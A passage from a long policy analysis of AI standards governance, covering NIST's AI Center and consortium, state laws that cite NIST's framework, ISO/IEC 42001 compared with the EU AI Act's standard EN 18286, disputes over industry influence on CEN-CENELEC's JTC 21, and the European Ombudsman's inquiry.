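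The Center gets practitioner knowledge that no public comment could supply. Under its agreements with leading AI developers, NIST has privileged access to models before and after release. The developers waive their terms of service so that NIST staff can try to break the models' safeguards, and both sides share results confidentially. The Center also has agreements with universities and with outside organisations such as METR and RAND. Confidentiality is probably necessary, since a published method for defeating a safeguard would help attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from checking which weaknesses the developers asked the Center to examine, or what it found and did not publish.

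Companies do not choose the Center's priorities by themselves. In the same briefing, NIST listed the Center's focus areas as supporting AI adoption, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and making American AI secure and protecting it from adversaries. The list omits fairness and misinformation, which can be explained without industry pressure.

NIST's consortium has changed in a similar direction. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and brought together more than 280 organisations, according to NIST's notice in the Federal Register. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in Wired that a new version of the members' agreement no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and included a request that members prioritise reducing "ideological bias". On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium.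 FedScoop reported that it would keep some of its earlier work but change its scope.

Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. New members can join if they have expertise, products, data or models to contribute, according to MeriTalk, and NIST takes qualified applicants in the order they apply. A civil-society group can therefore qualify by offering expertise, but the rules do nothing to balance the membership, and a large company will find it easier to provide several specialists and a model to test. The consortium's task groups include one on documentation for AI systems and one on chemical and biological security, according to ANSI (2026). NIST carried the second over from the old consortium (NIST, 2026), so the consortium still covers at least one serious risk after the removal of "safety" from its name.

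### Standards for AI agents

In February 2026 the Center started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the initiative aims to foster "industry-led" standards. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its three strands. The Center will help industry develop standards and support American leadership in international bodies, encourage open-source protocols for agents, and fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank, for instance, needs to know whose agent is asking to move money and whether the owner authorised the request.

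Companies have a commercial reason to solve these problems, since few customers would give an agent access to their accounts if a stranger could hijack it with a hidden instruction on a web page. The Center also asked the public for advice on agent security and received about 400 submissions, according to NIST. Its questions covered new threats, ways to measure security, and limits on what an agent can access, but not the risk that an agent works as its owner intends and harms somebody else, for example by flooding a small business with fake enquiries. That risk may enter the work later, but neither the three strands nor the questions include an obvious place to raise it.

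NIST is also trying to influence formal standards before their scope is settled. In a pilot project, it writes early texts called "zero drafts" on testing AI systems and on documenting models and datasets. It takes public comments and plans to submit the drafts to standards bodies. NIST hopes the project will broaden participation, and it might, because commenting on a draft takes much less effort than sitting on a committee for three years.

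The names of these bodies may change again. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a 29 September order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. By November the Center had a new acronym, CAISSI, which appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that agencies have applied the order unevenly. NIST's website still lists the framework under its old name.

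### State laws that refer to the framework

A few states have given NIST's documents some legal force. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as unlawful discrimination or inciting people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

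A company does not qualify for the Texas defence on this ground if it merely owns a copy of the profile, or if it follows the profile but learns of a violation from the attorney general. The defence also matters less than it would under a stricter law, because the state has to prove intent, and unequal results for different groups are not enough to prove intent to discriminate. The employer whose software shortlisted fewer women would therefore have a good answer to a claim under this Act even if it had never heard of NIST, although federal employment law would still apply.

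Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given the framework much more weight. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending, and to run a risk management programme modelled on NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A company that found and corrected a violation could have used its compliance with one of them as a defence. Businesses objected to the cost, and the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the Act with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations and human review of decisions, and drops both the risk management requirement and the defence. In Montana, a company that uses AI to control critical infrastructure must have a risk management policy that takes account of NIST's framework or a similar standard.

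The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST could change the defence by revising the profile, without a vote by the Texas legislature. If NIST extended the Action Plan's deletions to the profile and removed information integrity, a company could meet the standard for the defence without considering misinformation.

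## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying an organisation's process, not its AI system

A company can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023, but no one certifies that a company follows NIST's framework. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, and an auditor can issue it without testing any of the organisation's software. The European Commission has decided that the standard does not meet the needs of the EU's AI Act, partly because the two define risk differently.

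### Who wrote it

The standard comes from SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI that works through the usual national delegations. ANSI, the American standards body, runs the secretariat, and the first chair, Wael William Diab, was a senior director at the Chinese technology company Huawei.

There is no good public count of how many SC 42 experts work for companies. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues argue in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) that large multinationals account for most participation in standards work generally. They add that European charities, small firms and universities may have less influence in SC 42 than in a European committee, because SC 42 draws its experts from around the world. Their argument is plausible, but it is based on how standards bodies usually work and is not a finding about SC 42.

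Much of the standard's focus on the organisation's own objectives, which critics might also see as a sign of industry's influence, comes from a template that ISO and IEC wrote for management-system standards in every industry. All these standards must use the template's main headings and core definitions, so SC 42 inherited its definition of risk. The shared template lets a company that already has a certified information-security system add AI to it without starting again.

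Lewis and colleagues give another reason why rights receive little attention. ISO and IEC discourage committees from writing legal compliance into standards, since laws differ between countries and such clauses could become barriers to trade. As a result, they write, committees confine fundamental rights and ethics to technical reports that contain no requirements. This claim is a little too strong, because ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess how their AI affects people.

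### What a certified organisation has to do

Suppose a software company that sells employers a tool for screening job applications wants a certificate to show its customers. It first decides which of its activities and products the management system will cover. It could cover only the hiring tool, or everything except the hiring tool. Power companies had similar freedom when they listed their own critical assets, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate states the scope, so a careful customer can see what the company left out.

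The company's top managers then adopt an AI policy and set objectives, which should be measurable where practicable. An annex lists possible objectives, such as fairness, safety and privacy, but the managers choose which to set. Next, the company sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It identifies risks that could help it reach its objectives or prevent it from doing so, and estimates how likely they are and how they would affect the company, individuals and society.

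A separate clause requires an impact assessment, in which the company considers what the tool could do to individuals, groups and society, both when customers use it as intended and when they foreseeably misuse it. The company must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment.

The company then chooses its controls, the measures it will use to deal with the risks. The standard lists 38, including recording where training data came from, planning how to tell users about incidents, and dividing responsibilities with suppliers. The company can add its own controls and leave out any on the list, but it must justify each choice in a document called a statement of applicability. It might leave out a control because its risk assessment found no need for one and no law requires it. Managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

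After an internal audit and a management review, the company hires a certification body, since ISO does not certify anyone. The auditors first read the company's documents, and later interview staff and examine records to see whether the company follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. The auditors can object if the company never assessed the tool's effect on applicants. But the standard sets no maximum error rate, so they cannot fail the company just because the tool makes many mistakes.

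### Two definitions of risk

ISO's general guide to risk management, ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO/IEC 42001 shortens this to "effect of uncertainty", but still requires the company to assess risks in light of its AI objectives. An effect can be good or bad, so an unexpected rise in sales counts as a risk, as does an unexpected lawsuit.

The AI Act grew out of European product-safety law and is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, without reference to a company's objectives.

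The hiring tool shows how much the two can differ. Its developers trained it on the records of employers that had mostly hired young people, and it learned to give lower scores to applicants with long careers. In one year, 400 qualified people over 50 apply through it, and it rejects 80 of them, or 20 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of qualified younger applicants. At the younger applicants' rate, it would reject only 20 of the older ones, so about 60 people lose a fair chance at a job because of their age.

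Suppose the company's objectives are to keep its customers and to halve the time they spend on screening. The 60 rejections threaten these objectives only if somebody notices, and rejected applicants rarely learn why. The company estimates a 2 per cent chance each year of a lawsuit costing €500,000, or an expected cost of €10,000 a year. Retraining the model would cost €150,000. The company could therefore rate the risk as low and leave the model unchanged.

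Under the Act's definition, the 60 rejections are the harm. They are already happening, so their probability is close to one. Their severity depends on how many applicants there are and what they lose. Neither the likelihood of a lawsuit nor its cost to the company affects the result.

This is an unflattering way to apply the ISO definition, and a conscientious company would do better. If its managers had chosen fairness as an objective, the rejections would count as a failure to meet it. The standard also requires the company's policy to commit to meeting applicable requirements, including age discrimination law. The Act leaves some discretion too, because the company that sells the tool first judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the importance of the 60 applicants depends much more on the managers' objectives under the ISO definition than under the Act.

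### The Commission's decision and the European draft

Article 17 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, which generally include hiring tools, to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate because it already existed and many companies were preparing for it. The European Commission found "foundational differences" between the two management systems in their concept of risk and overall objective, and concluded that the standard was unsuitable for Article 17.

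The European committee on AI standards therefore wrote its own standard. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft released for comment that October, is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than one might expect from the Commission's verdict. An annex matches most of its main clauses with clauses in the ISO standard, though not the one on operating and monitoring AI systems, and the paragraph on recording corrective action is identical in both. The draft takes its definitions of "audit", "policy" and "process" from the ISO template, some with small changes. Its definition of "risk" comes from a companion European draft on risk management, which follows the Act.

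They also redefined "quality" as meeting the requirements of the law. ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard, includes customers' expectations, and a customer such as an employer might be satisfied with a tool that rejects older applicants. The draft keeps something like ISO's idea of risk in one clause, on what might stop the management system from working, with a warning not to confuse this with risks from the AI system.

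| | ISO/IEC 42001 | prEN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Responsible management of AI in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act, to protect health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Choice of measures | The company may leave out listed controls if it gives reasons | The company may choose its methods but must show that it meets every legal requirement that applies |
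| Testing | The company sets its own criteria for release | Test plans need numerical limits or another suitable way to judge the results |
| Serious incidents | The company plans how to inform users | The company must also report to the authorities within two, ten or 15 days, depending on the type |

The last row could matter to the 60 applicants. The draft's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so a company that traced illegal age discrimination to its tool would probably have to tell the authorities within 15 days. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it could handle the problem internally unless some other law required a report.

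The draft is much less strict about consulting the people affected. Companies "should consider" consultation about fundamental rights, which is only a recommendation to think about it. An example calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing a recruitment system, but examples in standards are not binding. Preventing environmental damage is also only a recommendation. The draft is weaker than its international model, ISO/IEC 42001, on reporting concerns about AI. ISO/IEC 42001 lists a reporting process among its controls, so a company has to justify leaving it out, while under the European draft a company "can" set one up.

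The difference between the two standards probably has more to do with the law than with who attended the meetings. Outside interests had a stronger position in Europe, where a small-business association led the working group. The consumer body ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But the draft is strict where the Act imposes a duty on providers, as with incident reports, and permissive where it does not, as with consultation. If consumer groups had driven the changes, they would probably have won stricter rules on consultation.

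CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026 as EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication with the claim "This standard changes everything", which is premature. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard has given a presumption of conformity since 14 October, when the Commission's decision to cite it took effect. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays the obligations for high-risk systems. The presumption is also narrow. In the draft, it mainly covered the management system and monitoring after sale. The draft left the details of risk management to the companion standard, so a company could meet EN 18286 and still have to show separately that it had dealt with the discrimination properly.

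The European route does not always involve an outside auditor either. Lewis and colleagues explain that companies may certify their own compliance for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring. The hiring company would therefore face an outside audit for its voluntary ISO certificate but not for the legal requirement. The Act partly makes up for this by letting market surveillance authorities demand documents and even the system's code, order corrections and take a product off the market.

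CEN and CENELEC are also considering adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in its own right, and opened an enquiry on it in November 2025, according to the catalogue entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. Adoption would not change the Commission's conclusion about Article 17. Companies could still use the standard for customers outside Europe, or for AI that the Act does not treat as high-risk.

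### The case for certifying a process

Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly object that the contrast between the two definitions understates what the standard does for outsiders. The impact assessment is one of its main requirements, and a company cannot drop it by writing a justification. The makers of the hiring tool would have to assess how it affects applicants, including those who never complain. A company that thought only about lawsuits might never compare rejection rates by age. Once that comparison is on file, the company will find it harder to claim it didn't know about a disparity.

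But the company only has to consider the results. It decides how much weight to give them and which interested parties may see them. A rejected applicant has no right under the standard to read the assessment, and neither does a customer unless the contract provides for it.

Supporters also point out that AI changes faster than standards do. Detailed tests written for the chatbots of 2023 would be of little use for the AI agents that companies sell now, but a requirement to reassess risks whenever a system changes significantly applies to both. It also works for risks that nobody can yet test for repeatably, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

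This is a good reason to have process standards, and the Commission seems to agree, since EN 18286 is one too. It objected to the purpose of the process in ISO/IEC 42001. The argument is less convincing as a reason to do without product tests. Age discrimination in hiring is a familiar risk, and a company that has the data can compare the rejection rates of two age groups without difficulty.

### Whether such schemes change behaviour

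ISO/IEC 42001 is too recent for good studies of its results, but researchers have studied similar schemes in other industries. The American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Member companies promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and relations with local communities. During the years the first large study covered, the programme had no compulsory outside audits and no real penalties for members that fell short.

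That study was *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox. They used official figures on toxic releases to compare about 3,600 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join the programme. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The study cannot fully rule out that members would have done even worse outside the programme, but it found no sign that membership helped.

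In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct statistically for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But their companion study the same year found that membership reduced accidents by about three per hundred plants a year, a fall of more than two-thirds.

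The two results fit the ISO definition of risk. An accident can destroy a company's plant, injure its staff and stop production, so preventing accidents serves the company's own objectives, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on neighbours. The studies did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, a voluntary scheme will do more about a hiring tool that crashes than about one that quietly rejects older people.

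ISO 9001 is a closer comparison in form, because outside auditors certify companies against it. David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and matching cannot completely remove that problem. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so the weak result on injuries does not count heavily against it. The result does suggest that better organisation will not automatically make a company much safer for people if the system is not designed for their safety.

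The evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is more encouraging. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined about 3,700 American facilities in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) and found that certified ones complied better with air pollution law. Unlike Responsible Care in its early years, ISO 14001 involved outside audits. The facilities also faced legal limits and government inspections, so the result is most relevant to AI where the law sets comparable duties.

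Outside audits can also be unreliable, because the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with about 470 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors hired by the plants often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

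Certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 may well be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, especially where national accreditation bodies supervise them. But inspectors in Gujarat could catch a false report by measuring the same chimney's emissions again. Someone rechecking the audit of the hiring company could confirm that an impact assessment exists and that managers discussed it. They could also measure how many older applicants the tool rejects, but the standard sets no limit to compare that number with.

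## European standards for the AI Act

EN 18286 is the first of a series of standards that the European Commission requested to support the AI Act. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is writing the series. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Bias baked in*, found that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the committee members it could identify. But in the committee's own questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

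### What the Commission requested

The European Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and revised the request in 2025 to match the final law. The standards are to cover ten subjects. Seven concern the AI system itself: data, logging (automatic records of what the system does), transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other three are risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The revised request covers only high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. General-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, have a separate code of practice.

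The Commission did not send the request to ETSI, which had published the banks' variant of TLS. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission reportedly thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. If so, it chose CEN and CENELEC partly to limit foreign companies' influence.

Before the AI Act, harmonised standards dealt with product safety, not fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure how long a toy burns, but it can't determine how many older applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject before it violates their rights. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that addressing fundamental rights in standards "might appear as a new challenge". It pointed out that the Commission's request had required CEN and CENELEC to bring in experts on those rights.

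None of the ten subjects is environmental damage. JTC 21 published a technical report on sustainable AI in February 2025, but technical reports give no presumption of conformity. The environmental coalition ECOS has mostly monitored JTC 21 without joining its technical discussions. Its absence from them might explain why the environment received so little attention, or ECOS may equally have stayed away because the request contained little for it to work on.

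### Two counts of one committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their internal platform shows only which national standards organisation appointed each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added others named in colleagues' posts, and a few from online material such as conference profiles. By January 2025 it had found 143 people.

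| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The committee's Inclusiveness Task Group, chaired by a representative of the trade union confederation ETUC, sent the questionnaire to committee members and experts in March 2025. It asked about matters such as their nationality and gender (ETUC, 2025) and about the interests they represented. The European Commission cited the result to the European Ombudsman in February 2026 as evidence against the claim that industry dominates. Yet in January 2025 the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It had no official figures on either occasion, and the membership list it can see does not show who employs the experts.

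Whether consultants were counted as "independents" could account for the whole difference. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 65 of the 143 people came from outside corporations and consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, that group would have numbered 72, a bare majority. If all 24 had done so, it would have reached 62 per cent. A self-employed consultant who advises two software companies and a ministry could truthfully choose either description, and JTC 21 members do not have to declare publicly who pays them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee, and outsiders do not know which clients' interests they are considering.

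The two counts also covered different people. The Commission said that more than 200 experts had registered, so the LinkedIn search missed over a quarter of them. The search may overrepresent consultants, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act gains more from advertising a seat on JTC 21 than a civil servant does. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to suspect a bias in who mentions the committee online. The questionnaire may have the opposite bias, since people who care about inclusiveness are more likely to answer questions about it. The Commission gave no response rate, and the full results are on a platform that outsiders cannot log in to.

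Figures for the national committees are more reliable, because a few committees publish their membership lists. The makeup of these committees also matters more to the final result, since only national standards organisations vote on the drafts. Over half of the 89 members of Britain's AI committee came from industry, and two came from civil society. Industry supplied 30 of the 52 members in the Netherlands and more than half in France, where civil society made up 4 per cent. Companies are therefore unlikely to be a minority where countries decide how to vote, whatever the balance in JTC 21's own working groups.

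### How participants describe influence

A company with offices in several countries can join the national standards organisation in each, and each organisation can appoint one of the company's employees to JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee. Participants in a meeting see only a speaker's name and country, not their employer. One long-standing expert described people from seven countries making very similar points, which looked like a consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen employees of one company, representing different countries, defend each other's comments.

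These accounts come from interviews with just over ten people, many of them anonymous, whom a critic of the technology industry selected. They are better evidence that the tactic exists than of how often it works. But the committee's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed on the record that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". He also said that many participants prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements.

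Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. They had to present the position agreed by their national committee, not simply Microsoft's. One expert thought they still had some discretion, because a delegate can abstain in a way that encourages others to object. Microsoft's Dublin office also hosted a full meeting of the European committee in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November, but hosting or sponsoring a meeting is poor evidence of influence over the text of the standards. The Commission responded that the national organisation chooses the venue and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath.

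Interviewees mentioned time most often as a barrier. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that collecting feedback from unions while attending the meetings was a full-time job. Experts usually pay their own travel costs, and a participant from one non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. An officer of a national AI committee estimated that about twenty people on the committee followed the work and at most five wrote anything. If this is typical, the shares in both counts are a poor guide to who drafts the standards.

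Civil society groups may also join after the first draft is written. In late 2024, more than a third of JTC 21's projects closely resembled ISO and IEC standards. Seven of those international standards had a named editor, and six of the editors worked for companies. The groups with special rights at CEN and CENELEC have no automatic right to attend ISO and IEC meetings. Even when a European working group writes a standard from scratch, it invites contributions, and a company can submit its existing internal AI policy. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said such companies "can set the frame".

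This isn't necessarily improper. A policy that engineers have already applied to real systems contains the practitioner knowledge a committee needs, and it is also cheap for its author to comply with. Comparing the submissions with the final text would help show whether the knowledge or the low cost of compliance mattered more, but CEN and CENELEC keep the submissions confidential.

The EU funds some counterweight to industry through annual grants to ECOS, ETUC, ANEC and Small Business Standards. The Commission has also paid for individual experts to attend, including through a call for applicants in early 2025. According to a CEN-CENELEC (2026) presentation, the four organisations can sit in any working group with the same rights as other experts. They can also file a formal opinion on a draft, which every voter sees during the ballot, but they cannot vote.

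They have done more with these rights than one would expect from their headcount. ANEC has experts in all the working groups. Small Business Standards chairs the group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so it is well placed to judge when the experts have reached consensus. Its members are also companies, but most have little in common with large ones such as Microsoft.

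### The case for industry expertise

The European Commission defended industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise" and that private companies will be the main users of the resulting standards. Companies' use of the standards is a reason to consult them, but a hiring standard will also affect job applicants, almost none of whom will ever read it.

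The need for expertise is a more persuasive reason to include AI companies. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that Commission officials at the committee's Copenhagen meeting in November 2025 blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical experts. The group writing the standard on datasets was appealing for more contributions at the time. Excluding AI companies would presumably have made the shortage worse. But the committee already had more than 200 experts, many of them from the world's largest technology companies. Either those companies did not send the people who knew how to write testable requirements, or such people are rare everywhere.

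### Fundamental rights in the risk-management draft

The risk-management standard is the most important of the series for people an AI system might harm, because it governs how providers look for possible harms and decide what to do about them. Its drafters first had to agree on what "risk" meant. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". Nobody had challenged that definition internationally until the Europeans had to apply it to a law. The European draft uses the Act's definition instead.

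The change of definition did not settle how much harm is too much. The Act requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but gives no numbers. The maker of the hiring tool can easily compare how often the tool rejects older and younger applicants, but there is no agreed limit on the difference, and better measurement would not provide one.

A standard can set a limit or prescribe a process. If it sets a limit, such as a maximum gap of two percentage points between the two rejection rates, a committee of mostly technical experts has decided how much discrimination European law tolerates. If it prescribes a process, the maker might have to test for bias, try to reduce it and record the outcome. Shrishak objected that a company could "tick all the boxes" and still cause the harm. Hallensleben similarly argued that standards focused on process make outcomes harder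 to enforce.

The Commission's checklist for assessing drafts makes the choice harder. Under it, a requirement should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A rule that makers of hiring tools must employ somebody who understands discrimination law might therefore fail, although it could do more for older applicants than many technical tests. A numerical limit would fit the checklist much better, but setting one is the kind of decision that critics least want a standards committee to make.

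The draft omits a catalogue of risks, which would have given companies a list of harms to consider. Some participants had contributed material for one, but the working group set it aside to finish the main standard sooner, according to ETUC, and planned to return to it as a separate project in 2026. Without a catalogue, the standard relies much more on each company to think of the risks itself. The pressure to hurry came from the Commission and the Act's deadlines, which is enough to explain the decision, though companies may have welcomed the shorter text.

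The draft was also contentious. By December 2025 the working group was finishing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests" and still clarifying which organisations the standard applied to. Civil society groups had another chance to comment at a workshop on risk management in April 2025. Another part of JTC 21 was preparing a document on assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights, which was not among those the Commission had requested. The document may be useful, but following it would not give companies a presumption of conformity.

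A separate draft standard covers bias. ETUC's summary of its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Read literally, this could hurt older applicants, because an employer that specified a preference for recent graduates might argue that the resulting age gap was wanted and therefore outside the standard's scope. The summary also includes the phrase "in the context of the AI Act", which should stop companies from excluding illegal discrimination this way, but much will depend on how the final text connects the two phrases.

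### The February 2025 review

In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the European Commission and its research centre reviewed the draft standards. The Commission says they reviewed all of them, but the April 2025 issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* lists six drafts and records preliminary assessments of five. The draft on bias, the subject with the most direct bearing on discrimination, was still awaiting its assessment.

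The officials' main criticisms concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. For example, tampering with a hiring tool's training data is both a cybersecurity problem and a risk to applicants, so it could belong in either of two standards, and each working group might assume that the other had covered it. The two groups held a joint meeting that spring to decide where cybersecurity risks should go, and the committee has a forum that looks for gaps and overlaps.

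Later in 2025 the Commission examined a new draft standard on cybersecurity and asked for so many improvements that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission also announced that it would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry, as well as at the end of the process.

Seven Commission officials have registered as observers on JTC 21. They explain the law to the experts but do not write the standards. The committee will still pay close attention to them, because its work has no legal effect without the Commission's approval. Government influence made the standards stricter here, unlike the White House's instructions to NIST.

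### Delay and the 2026 amendment

The Commission had wanted the standards finished in 2025, because the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In April 2025 the committee still expected to release its drafts for public comment one after another over the summer. Its workload was so heavy that it published a paper on managing stress. By December the draft on quality management was the only European text that had reached public enquiry, alongside an international draft on logging.

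| Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Public enquiry open until 22 January 2026 |
| Risk management | Drafters finishing their review of reconsideration requests |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry planned for 23 January |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned for 11 February |
| Conformity assessment | Editorial team restarted, enquiry planned by February |
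| Cybersecurity | Comprehensive rewrite under way |
| Data, including bias | Two working drafts expected by early 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission called the standards "long-overdue". A lack of experts was one cause of the delay. Another, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, was the argument over adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which held up work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission later judged that standard unsuitable. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of stalling because they preferred to settle AI standards at ISO and IEC. The interviewees may be right about that preference, but stalling was risky while the legal duties had a fixed start date, because a company could have had to comply without a standard to help it.

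In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties only when standards and other support were available, subject to a final deadline. Companies that disliked the duties could then have postponed them by slowing down the standards committee. The European Parliament and the Council instead adopted an amendment with fixed dates in 2026. Duties for standalone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

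The delay gave companies more time to comply, whether or not they caused it, and left the people the Act is meant to protect waiting longer for that protection. A voluntary code was a possible alternative to postponement. New duties to label AI-generated content took effect in August 2026 with the help of such a code, which more than 180 organisations had signed.

Article 41 of the Act also lets the European Commission write the missing rules itself, by adopting common specifications that would serve the same purpose as a harmonised standard without involving the committee. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use this power, because it valued a process that reflects current technology and a consensus between industry and society. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its argument is reasonable, but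 its decision also meant that the committee faced little immediate risk of being replaced by the Commission.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It relied on the *James Elliott Construction* and *Public.Resource.Org* rulings to argue that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the public should be able to see how committees write them.

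The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September by sending the Commission a list of questions and asking to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not law, and that it must refuse to release them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but not on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

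The Commission objected that conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI companies. This is a good argument against those rules but not against disclosure, since a consultant who had to name three clients could still attend every meeting, and other experts would know how to interpret what the consultant said. Asked about publishing the groups' composition and documents, the Commission replied only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. That concern is easier to understand for drafts, which might compete with the standards that national organisations sell, than for a list of members' employers.

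Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewing the substance of the standards, and working to increase civil society's participation. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so, a request the office put in the headline of its news item, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

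This decision does not settle the dispute about membership, though both sides can quote parts of it, because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions and has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. A finding that the Commission did its job properly is consistent with either count of the members.

### The first citation and the proposed reform

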